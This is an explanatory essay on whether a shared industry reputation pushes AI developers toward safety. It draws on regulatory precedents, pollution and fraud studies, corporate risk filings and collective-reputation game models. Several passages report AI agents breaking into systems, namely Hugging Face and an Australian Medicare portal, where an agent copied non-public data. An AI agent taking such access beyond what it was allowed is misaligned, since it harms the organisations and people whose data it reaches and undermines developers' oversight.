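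Officials may get better at working out who is to blame. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response. The caucus could spare other companies a hasty law if it finds that a failure was specific to one company, but it will give lawmakers a much stronger case for a law if it finds a fault that companies share.

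### Votes against data centres

On the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of the 47 votes. A limit on a building's size or power supply affects a careful developer as much as a reckless one, so these votes would be a severe collective penalty if voters had meant to punish AI companies for being unsafe.

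Most of them seem to have had other reasons. In a national survey that Lundry cites, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, 15% said strain on the grid, 13% said water use, and only 15% said harm from AI. OpenAI paid for that survey, and it would rather have voters worry about electricity than about its models. But a university poll in New Jersey supports the same conclusion. Voters there split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town. Living near a data centre doesn't make a dangerous model more of a threat, so the difference must come from local effects such as noise, land and power bills.

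Fear of AI may still have added votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But some people may have come to dislike AI because they were angry about a data centre, and those who disliked AI may have been thinking of jobs or schools rather than break-ins.

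### When only the guilty firm pays

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the next year.

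Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits. In March 2024 California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles, and by 2025 it was providing more than 200,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Wang and Laufer's claim that cities suspended approvals for other operators after the accident doesn't fit California, where state agencies issue the permits. Waymo may have faced more suspicion for a while, but it also lost its strongest rival.

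An earlier and worse accident had limited effects too. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests. But two weeks after the crash, California began accepting applications to test cars with no human driver inside, under rules approved before the crash. In December, Waymo opened a commercial taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, close to where the woman had died.

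Officials could single out Cruise and Uber because they dealt with each company separately. Each operator in California needed its own permits and had to report its collisions, so the state could remove one company without writing a new law. The state also had a complaint specific to Cruise, about what the company had told investigators. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no permit to train or release a model, so officials would have none to revoke after a disaster. They can still sue a single company under existing law, as eight state attorneys general did in October 2026 when they accused OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws. But a lawsuit can take years, and lawmakers who want to be seen acting within weeks will be tempted to write a rule for everyone. Licensing might therefore protect careful developers from their rivals' disasters, although many would dislike it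 for other reasons.

### Would a disaster curb AI research?

People who study AI risk disagree about whether even a large disaster would lead to strong rules. Optimists cite nuclear power, while sceptics cite COVID-19, which killed millions of people without persuading governments to do much to prevent the next pandemic. The pseudonymous lc (2022) sided with the optimists in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the replies contain most of the arguments people still use.

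lc thinks what matters most is whether the public believes the government should have prevented the disaster. Voters think a reactor meltdown must never happen, but they don't really expect anyone to prevent pandemics. If a technology company released AI agents that killed large numbers of people, everyone would know whom to blame, and politicians would compete to condemn it. lc expected Congress to create an agency like the FDA, which approves new medicines, and expected the company at fault to at least close its AI research.

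One reply objected that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory, and that the story was too complicated for campaigners to use. In May 2025, Trump restricted funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the White House said that such research had probably caused the pandemic. Blaming a laboratory did lead to rules for other laboratories, but it took five years.

An AI disaster could be just as hard to explain. Donald Hobson, another participant, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case against AI, but the public has moved on and nobody knows which AI it was. The developer responsible and its rivals might then all escape penalty.

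Rules might also fail to stop the research. Nuclear regulation restricted power stations but largely spared weapons, and governments might likewise restrict commercial AI while continuing their own programmes. AI chips are also easier to buy than uranium, and anyone can copy software. Another participant replied that this depends on how much computing power the most capable AI needs. If only very large companies can afford it, a government can find and control them, as it does with reactors. Training frontier models still requires enormous data centres, which supports the nuclear comparison, though the comparison would weaken if someone copied a finished model.

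Rob Bensinger thought lc's title was too confident and said a disaster could plausibly either delay or hasten the arrival of very powerful AI. Another commenter agreed that a large disaster would bring strict rules, but worried that a small one, which they thought more likely, wouldn't. The events of 2026 fit that worry so far. By early December, the break-ins had led to letters, subpoenas and draft bills, but no binding federal law. This is a weak test, because the attacks killed nobody and even the rules that followed Three Mile Island took more than a year.

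The largest obstacle in the United States is President Trump. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that he has rolled back the Biden administration's AI policies and tried to stop states from making their own. He argues that rules would help China overtake the United States. After the break-ins, he said he would "only encourage AI" and leave misconduct to the Department of Justice and other law enforcement. In September, he signed a voluntary accord with the companies instead of proposing a law.

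Congress can override Trump's veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They could also attach AI rules to a bill that would be too politically damaging for Trump to veto. Some Republicans already support slowing AI down, and Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could persuade enough of the others. Senator Bernie Sanders hopes Trump may change his position, because "he changes his mind every day".

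## Harms that reputation does not punish

A company suffers a reputational penalty for a harm only if people it depends on notice the harm, connect it with the company or its industry, and resent it. Companies that pollute seem to lose little beyond the cost of fines and clean-up, while companies that deceive their investors lose several times the amount of their legal penalties. Reputation alone may therefore give AI developers little reason to prevent harms to the public at large. A shared reputation can also give rivals a reason to keep quiet about one another's failures.

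### Noticing a harm and tracing it

Warning others about a bad product takes effort, and strangers get the benefit. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, argues that news about sellers therefore spreads slowly and gives too much weight to extreme experiences. He cites a comparison that found an average correlation of only 0.18 between online ratings and a professional testing magazine's scores. The people who wrote those ratings at least knew what they had bought, whereas a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not know that any AI was involved.

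Even when people notice a harm, they may not know who made the system behind it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 3,828 incidents in which people misused AI, for instance to run scams or spread disinformation. For 1,706 of them, the records list no organisation that supplied or ran the system.

When people can't tell which company's model made a fake video, they can still blame AI companies in general, so a shared reputation could in principle punish this kind of harm. The Superfund fee similarly charged chemical producers as a group. But a developer that blocks fake videos then suffers as much as the one whose model made them, so neither gains much by blocking them.

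### Pollution and fraud

A company can cause obvious, easily traced harm and still lose little business if the victims have no dealings with it. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The chemicals harm people who fish downstream, but those people can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. The company's actual customers have little reason to leave, since the dumping doesn't make the plated metal any worse. Economists call harm to people who are neither a firm's customers nor its investors *third-party harm*.

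*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) tested whether companies lose more from environmental violations than the law makes them pay. It used an event study to measure the fall in a company's value after the first press report of a violation, then subtracted the fines, damages and clean-up costs and treated the remainder as lost reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the first report was of an allegation, and by 1.58% when it was of formal charges. For a company worth $10 billion, those would be losses of $169 million and $158 million.

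Legal penalties could account for most of the fall in polluters' share value. Karpoff and colleagues had penalty data for 148 cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for clean-up or compliance was $93.6 million. Legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but its shares fell by only 0.62%. This is probably because investors had already heard about some of the cases, particularly those that the press first reported when the company settled, rather than because pollution improved the company's reputation. Without the cases first reported at settlement, lost reputation made up about 20.5% of the fall in value, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

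The size of the fall was related to the eventual fine or damage award, but not to the type of harm. If investors had been worried about public outrage, some kinds of pollution would probably have cost companies more than others. There may still have been a reputational loss that researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The cases also all came from one newspaper and predate social media. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

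The same kind of calculation gives a very different answer for companies that publish false accounts. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) attributes two-thirds of these companies' loss in value to reputation. Another part of the loss is the share price returning to what it would have been without the deception.

| Part of the loss in company value | Environmental violations | False accounts |
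|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | about 80% | about 9% |
| Correction of an inflated share price | none | about 25% |
| Lost reputation | about 20%, not distinguishable from zero | about 67% |

Investors who learn that a company lied about its profits have reason to charge it more for capital, and its suppliers may want payment in advance. Both are protecting themselves and don't need to care about anyone else. Customers do the same, as they did when they learned that Beech-Nut's apple juice for infants was coloured sugar water. An earlier study by Karpoff and Lott estimated that lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty for frauds of this kind.

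Harming third parties can still damage a company's reputation. A company that falsifies its pollution records may make customers wonder what else it falsifies, and a town may refuse to let a known polluter build a new plant. AI agents that break into computers are a similar case. Hugging Face was a third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but a business that uses OpenAI's agents could reasonably worry about what they might do on its own network. Customers have less reason to worry about a model that helps someone else spread disinformation.

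None of these studies measured losses at rival companies. But if a polluter's own customers and investors don't punish it beyond the legal cost, they are unlikely to punish its competitors. Rivals have more to fear from lawmakers, because people who live near a chemical plant can vote even if they buy no chemicals. The gas leak at Bhopal mainly killed people who lived nearby, and the chemical industry's later troubles came largely from insurers and governments. The shared penalty for third-party harm therefore depends heavily on whether the victims have political influence.

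The law doesn't always make up for reputation's failure to punish harm. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of civil cases under the American Clean Air Act, estimates that breaking the law was profitable in 36% of cases even after the company paid its fine. Almost every large violation was profitable, and fines would have to be four times higher to remove the gains. Brady and colleagues also found that average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies that paid them.

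### AI harms in company filings

Publicly traded companies in the United States must disclose *material* risks to investors, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If harms to the public rarely hurt AI companies, the companies would probably leave those harms out of their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved.

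The researchers collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with them. For each incident, the researchers looked for the same type of risk in the company's filings before the incident and in its next regular filing. They also counted a separate report of the incident as disclosure afterwards. They could make this comparison for 1,901 incidents.

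| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from before and after the incident both listed that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but neither filing included that type of risk.

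Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of *system failures*, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2% of *social system harms*, such as disinformation, damage to news media and the concentration of power. They also failed to disclose the relevant risk for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, compared with 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

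Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed 62% of system failures in advance, but only 1% of social harms. To test whether this gap could arise just from which companies had which incidents, they randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. With the types shuffled, the figures would have been 54% and 29%. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each showed the same gap in their own filings, so it doesn't come only from comparing different companies.

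These results fit the findings on pollution. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue its maker, and a customer can buy another brand, but nobody in particular has a claim when the quality of public information declines. Fraud also fits this pattern. The relevant risk was missing for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, many of them cases like fake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost money, but American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

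Still, disclosure is only indirect evidence about penalties. Allmendinger and colleagues had data on what companies wrote, but not on what the incidents cost them. A company may leave out a harm that cost it money, for instance because the amount was too small to matter to a firm of Alphabet's size. It may also warn of risks that have never cost it anything. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk for 85% of incidents involving toxic content or discrimination against groups, but since then they have failed to do so for only 3%. Penalties for such incidents can hardly have changed that much. Companies began disclosing many types of risk at about the same time after ChatGPT's release, so they may have been responding to general concern about AI.

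The study also leaves out most frontier developers, because private companies don't publish these filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic also had many.

Even companies that warn of a risk rarely say when it has happened. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves, so people who want to judge a company by its failures will learn about most of them from someone else. Of the 845 incidents in the first row of the table, 45% led to no change in the relevant passage, and another 44% led to changes that added nothing about the risk.

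### Why rivals may prefer silence

A shared penalty gives a company's competitors a reason to want its failures hidden. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if it reported a failure itself, and $1.5 billion if outsiders discovered it later. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence costs the developer $450 million on average, so silence is cheaper. If each rival would lose a fifth as much as the developer in either case, a rival would lose $200 million after a report, but only $90 million on average if the developer kept quiet. These figures are invented, but any rival whose losses are proportional to the developer's prefers silence whenever the developer does.

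If customers responded to a developer's failure by moving to its rivals, a rival that learned of the failure would want to publicize it. Rivals are well placed to expose failures, since they understand the technology and hire one another's staff. But when one developer's failure damages the whole industry's reputation, rivals lose their reason to speak. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any AI developer has covered for another. Developers also can't control everyone who might reveal a failure. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July break-in itself.

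It is hard to measure how much companies hide, because failures that nobody outside the company hears about leave no public record. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified responses to AI incidents in 6,893 news articles and found enough evasion to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial", but that category only covers responses to failures that became public.

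A developer that keeps an incident quiet also deprives its rivals of a chance to correct the same fault. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records of its own models' behaviour for similar incidents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Developers could warn each other without publicity by sharing incident reports in confidence, as some proposals recommend, but confidential reports would not make customers or voters more cautious.

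### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a failure can stay out of sight. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain private data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

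The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email, so the government was also responsible for some of the delay.

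OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, but the delay caused much of the anger. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in October to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry.

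Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and because its staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff. These are the company's own explanations, but the delay doesn't prove that it was trying to protect its reputation, since a company determined to keep the breach secret could have said nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

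OpenAI might have avoided the hearing, the apology and the headlines by keeping quiet. When politicians condemn a late report, they give companies a reason to report sooner only if the companies expect someone to find out anyway. OpenAI does seem to have changed its practice, since it told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. It also told the inquiry that it would support a law requiring developers to report such incidents, which would also apply to its competitors.

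### Disasters larger than a company

A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can cut its yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and that it would have to bear the full cost of a disaster until it had nothing left. The table shows how much this reduction would be worth each year to society and to the developer.

| Harm from the disaster | Average harm prevented per year | Average saving for the developer per year |
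|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

For disasters that cause up to $100 billion of harm, the developer has as much reason to prevent them as society does. Above that amount, it saves no more by preventing a larger disaster. It would refuse to spend $1 billion a year on the precaution even if that would prevent $50 billion of harm. It would also have no financial reason to prefer a precaution against the worst disaster in the table to one that is equally effective against a disaster a hundredth as large.

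Even if the disaster also wiped out four rivals worth $100 billion each, the industry would lose $500 billion in total, only half the harm in the third row. The developer that chose whether to take the precaution would still lose just $100 billion. Its executives may also care about the victims or fear for their own lives, but those motives are separate from protecting the company's reputation.

A reputational penalty also comes too late to undo the harm. This matters less for frequent small accidents, because companies learn from each penalty to avoid the next accident. They cannot learn this way before a one-time catastrophe, so the penalty can only deter them if they foresee it. In the most extreme cases, the customers and governments that would have imposed the penalty might not survive.

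The usual reply is that smaller failures would provoke a penalty before a catastrophe happened, and the events of 2026 give this some support. The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, but it led OpenAI to search its records, and it found the Medicare break-in there. That discovery strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitors models in real time during training, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents.

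A near miss is much easier to hide than a disaster, and people who hear of it might be reassured that nothing worse happened. It also only warns of disasters that resemble it. For example, a break-in at a statistics portal might lead companies to control their agents' access to the internet without making them any more careful about models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

The protection that near misses offer therefore depends on how many become public. Suppose ten occur before each catastrophe, and each has a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public hears of at least one before the catastrophe is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If each has only a 5% chance, this falls to about 40%. A law requiring developers to report near misses could raise those odds considerably, provided developers expected a worse penalty for hiding a failure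 than for reporting it.

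## What a shared penalty does to each firm's incentives

A shared reputation gives a firm less reason to be careful itself and more reason to make its rivals careful. Spending money to protect the reputation makes less sense if a competitor may ruin it anyway, but that risk may also justify spending money to stop the competitor. A small model shows how strong these two effects can be.

### Five firms with one reputation

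Suppose that five AI developers each have a reputation worth 100. A careless developer has a 20% chance of a disaster in any year, and a careful one has a 2% chance. Being careful costs 10 a year. These numbers are illustrative.

If the reputations are separate, a disaster destroys only the reputation of the developer responsible. Care cuts a developer's expected loss from 20 to 2, so it saves 18 for a cost of 10. All five take care, and each expects to end the year with 88, which is 98 minus the cost of care.

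Now suppose that any disaster destroys all five reputations. Care then helps a developer only if the other four get through the year without a disaster, because otherwise the developer loses its reputation whatever it does. The value of care is therefore 18 times the chance that the other four avoid disaster.

| Careful developers among the other four | Chance that all four avoid disaster | Value of care | Worth the cost of 10? |
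|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2% | 16.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 75.3% | 13.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 61.5% | 11.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 50.2% | 9.0 | No |
| 0 | 41.0% | 7.4 | No |

There are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no developer can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In one all five developers are careful, and in the other all five are careless. Each expects to end the year with about 80 in the first and about 33 in the second. They would all prefer the first, but a developer whose rivals are all careless would give up 10 to gain only 7.4 by becoming careful.

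That developer's care would also benefit its rivals. Each of the five would gain 7.4, or about 37 in total. The developer would pay the whole cost of its care but get only a fifth of the benefit, so it is tempted to free ride.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) finds the same two outcomes in airline security. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but usually has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt. In the paper's two-airline example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening saves an airline 200 if the other one screens too, but only 180 if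 it doesn't, so at a cost of 185, either both airlines screen or neither does.

Both models assume that a second disaster does no further harm, because the plane has already been destroyed or the reputation already lost. If each disaster instead took a fixed 5 from every rival, regardless of how many other disasters occurred, care would be worth 18 to a developer whatever its rivals did.

Rivals' carelessness could even make care more valuable. Suppose lawmakers overlook a single disaster but close the industry if two developers have disasters in the same year, and there is no other penalty. One developer's care then matters only if exactly one of the other four has a disaster. Its care is worth 1.4 if the others are careful and 7.4 if they are careless. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar point about vaccination, which a person has little reason to get if everyone else already has. In this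 example nobody takes care, because even 7.4 is less than the cost of care.

### More firms, and a way out

Care is harder to sustain in larger groups. When the penalty is fully shared and a firm's rivals are all careless, care is worth 14.4 to each firm in a group of two, 11.5 in a group of three and 9.2 in a group of four. The careless outcome first becomes stable with four firms, because care is then worth less to each firm than it costs. With 31 firms, the careful outcome is no longer stable either. A firm's 30 careful rivals have about a 45% chance of at least one disaster among them, which lowers the value of its own care to 9.8, again less than the cost.

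Kunreuther and Heal found that the effect of group size depends on how harm spreads. A bomb in a transferred bag can destroy only one plane, so with a very large number of careless airlines, the expected damage they do to a careful one is at most 63% of the loss from a bomb. But one infected computer can infect every other on its network, so the benefit of protecting one more computer falls to zero as the number of unprotected ones grows. A shared reputation is more like the network, because a single disaster can harm every firm at once. The incentive to take care may survive with only a handful of frontier developers, but it would be weaker if the public also blamed them for the failures of hundreds of smaller AI companies.

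A few careful firms can sometimes lead the rest to stop being careless. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) calls the smallest group that can do this the *minimum critical coalition*. In the five-developer example, this coalition has two members. Once two developers are reliably careful, care is worth 11.1 to the third, then 13.6 to the fourth and 16.6 to the fifth.

The first two developers would gain even if nobody followed them. Each would expect to end the year with 39, compared with 33 if all five stayed careless, whereas a developer that started alone would expect only 30. But the two would have to trust each other to pay for care, and the other three would have to see that they were doing so. Developers can't easily observe how carefully a rival tests its models.

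### When rivals lose only part of their reputation

In most industries, a disaster hurts the firm responsible more than its rivals. Let *s* be the share of a firm's remaining reputation that each rival's disaster destroys, so that *s* is 0 for separate reputations and 1 for full sharing. If the other four firms are careless, the value of care is

18 × (1 − 0.2*s*)^4.

This equals the cost of 10 when *s* is about 0.68. Each developer takes care whatever the others do if *s* is lower than that, but when *s* is higher, no developer gains by taking care if all the others are careless. If several disasters at rivals did no more harm than one, the threshold would be about 0.75.

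The next table also shows what a careful developer would pay to make one careless rival careful, if the other three were already careful.

| Share *s* lost through a rival's disaster | Value of own care if rivals are careful | Value of own care if rivals are careless | Value of reforming one careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.64 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
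| 1 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 16.6 |

The third row uses the estimate by Bai and colleagues that uncontaminated Chinese dairy exporters suffered 64% as much as contaminated ones. That is just below the threshold, so taking care would still be barely worthwhile. The second row is close to the case of American toy makers in 2007, when the shares of companies without recalls lost about 30% as much as those of companies with recalls. In the study of AI incidents at five financial firms, the industry as a whole lost less than 1% as much as those firms did on average. These studies measured exports and share prices, which are only rough substitutes for the value of a reputation. Still, they suggest that spillovers are usually too small to make all firms careless. But small spillovers also give firms little reason to police one another.

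### Paying for a rival's care

A careful developer would pay up to 16.6 a year to reform the last careless one if reputation were fully shared, and nothing if reputations were separate. If a disaster at the careless developer would bring each rival new business worth 10, reforming that developer would cost each rival 1.8 a year in expected business.

A developer with careful rivals should want to be careful too, since its own care is worth 16.6 to it and costs 10. A developer that stays careless must therefore differ from the others, perhaps because it underestimates the risk or because care costs it more. If care costs it 20, its four rivals would have to pay it just over 3.4 to make care worthwhile, and they would gain a total of 66 from its care. But if developers pay rivals to be careful, every developer has a reason to exaggerate what care costs it.

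Policing also creates its own free-rider problem, because each rival would prefer the others to pay for it. Suppose that watching and correcting the careless developer costs 20. No single rival would pay that for a benefit of 16.6, although the four together gain more than three times the cost.

A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem, and a shared reputation makes firms willing to accept much more expensive rules. The next table shows how the five developers would behave at different costs of care.

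| Cost of care per developer | Separate reputations | Full sharing, each decides alone | Full sharing, would all accept a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.4 | Careful | Careful | Yes, but they don't need one |
| 7.4 to 16.6 | Careful | All careful or all careless | Yes |
| 16.6 to 18 | Careful | Careless | Yes |
| 18 to 57.6 | Careless | Careless | Yes |
| Above 57.6 | Careless | Careless | No |

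Developers with separate reputations would never agree to spend more than 18 on care. With full sharing, each would accept a cost of up to 57.6 if the other four had to pay it too, because the precautions would protect it from all five possible disasters. The fourth row is the strongest case for using a shared reputation to enforce safety, since it covers precautions that no developer would take for the sake of its own reputation alone. But developers would take these precautions only if someone enforced them. Otherwise they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being careless whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if everyone had been careful.

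A small fine can be enough to enforce careful behaviour if such behaviour is already one of the stable outcomes. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that would make an airline screen its bags even if no other airline did. For the five developers, with care costing 10, an expected fine of just over 2.6 a year would be enough. They also suggest that an airline association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. This would give careful airlines some power over careless ones, which a shared reputation alone does not.

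### What other economists found

In the five-developer model, firms are either careful or careless for a single year. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, let firms choose any level of quality and let their shared reputation change gradually. They had in mind apple growers in Washington State, whose customers know the state but not the farm. Reputation rises when average quality is higher than customers expect and falls when it is lower. In the long run, quality settles where

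extra price from a better reputation = (1 + *rN*/*γ*) × extra cost of better quality.

Here *N* is the number of firms, *r* is the rate at which they discount future income and *γ* is how fast customers learn. With *r* at 5% a year and *γ* at 0.5, the bracket is 1.1 for one firm, 1.5 for five and 2 for ten. With ten firms, each would therefore stop improving quality when customers would still pay twice the cost of a further improvement.

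This may understate the problem, because the formula assumes that when the shared reputation changes, other firms change their quality by the same amount. Winfree and McCluskey also work out what a firm would do if it took its rivals' quality as fixed, and the multiplier for ten firms is then 11. Their evidence from the apple trade is mainly illustrative. Growers had a reason to neglect taste, since the grading system rewarded colour, shape and size, and Washington's best-known apple was selling for low prices. But a grading system that ignores taste would cause some of that trouble even if each grower had a separate reputation.

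Winfree and McCluskey suggest two remedies. The first is a minimum quality standard, which would increase every firm's profits. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2010), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, also find that such standards help when customers can't trace a product to its maker. The second is for growers to threaten to lower their own quality for a while if one of them lets quality fall. This threat is a poor model for AI, because developers would have to punish a reckless rival by becoming reckless themselves.

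Expelling the rival would be a better threat. According to *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Simhon and colleagues, 2014), members of a group have a stronger incentive to invest in quality than they would alone if the group can monitor them perfectly and expel those who don't invest. That incentive grows with the size of the group. So adding members can improve or worsen behaviour, depending on whether the group can detect and remove free riders.

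A shared name can sometimes improve behaviour without any policing. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) models two firms that sell under either a shared name or separate names. Customers don't know whether either firm is competent, and a competent firm must keep spending money to do good work. In one version of the model, only a competent firm that spends the money can succeed. A single success under its own name proves the firm's competence, and it can then stop spending because another success would not improve customers' opinion of it.

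Under a shared name, customers can't tell which firm succeeded, so one success leaves them with doubts. Suppose each firm has an even chance of being competent and competent firms almost never fail when they try. After two successes, customers think there is an 83% chance that the next firm is competent. After one success and one failure, they put it at 50%. A firm that has succeeded once therefore still has a reason to work for a second success. The drawback is free riding, which matters more to patient firms because it weakens the longer-term rewards for good work. Neeman and colleagues conclude that a shared name gives firms a stronger incentive than separate names do if the firms are impatient enough, and that this advantage shrinks as more firms share the name.

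Safety is more like another version of their model, which assumes that a competent firm that makes the effort never fails, so a failure proves incompetence. In this version, a shared name helps when customers start with a low opinion of the firms and hurts when they start with a high one. A firm with its own name may give up after a failure, because customers have concluded that it is incompetent. Under a shared name, customers can't be sure which firm failed, so the firm can still repair its reputation. Polls suggest that the AI industry has a poor reputation, which would favour a shared name. But even careful developers may have disasters, and the public usually knows which company was responsible, so neither version fits AI well.

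Tirole explains how the same group can end up with a good or a bad reputation. In a simple version of his model, a seller who could profit from cheating stays honest if

gain from cheating < *δ* × *x* × (value of being trusted).

Here *x* is the chance that a future buyer learns of the cheating, and *δ* is how much the seller values the next period, allowing for the chance of leaving the business. If buyers distrust the whole group, a seller gains nothing from a clean record, so a bad reputation can last.

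His model is less favourable to full sharing than the five-developer example, because no opportunist would stay honest with *x* at zero. Five careful developers can stay careful even with full sharing because a developer that caused a disaster would destroy a large asset that it partly owns. One seller among thousands has almost no effect on the group's reputation, so it needs a personal record to protect if it is to have a reason to stay honest.

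### Applying the model to AI developers

Real developers differ greatly in size. Suppose one has a reputation worth 200 and the other four have reputations worth 75 each, so the total is still 500. The large developer takes care whatever the others do, because its care is worth 14.7 under full sharing even if all its rivals are careless. For a small developer, care is worth only 6.8 if the large one is careful and the other three small ones are not. All four small developers may therefore stay careless and free ride on the large one's care.

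The large developer would gain about 100 a year if the small ones became careful, so it could pay the entire cost of their care, 40, and still be much better off. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) analyzes more generally when a change by some firms leads the rest to follow, if firms are unequal. But the advantage of size disappears if care costs more for a larger company. A delay of one month may cost a leading developer far more than it costs a start-up.

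A prize for being first raises the cost of being careful. Suppose that one of five equal developers will win a prize worth 50 by releasing a new kind of model first. If all are careful, each has a 20% chance of winning, but one that skips its safety tests raises its own chance to 40%. The extra chance is worth 10, which brings the total cost of care to 20, so a firm profits by skipping the tests even if all four rivals are careful. A prize of just over 33 would be enough to make this true. If all five skip the tests, each again has a 20% chance. A rule that slowed them all equally would not change any firm's chance of winning.

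Developers have more reason to be careful if the winner would lose the prize after a disaster. If a disaster at any developer destroyed the prize as well, a developer with careful rivals would expect 89.4 from being careful and 88.5 from being careless, so being careful would be slightly better. A winner that expects to make its money quickly, or to become too important for governments to punish, has less reason to be careful.

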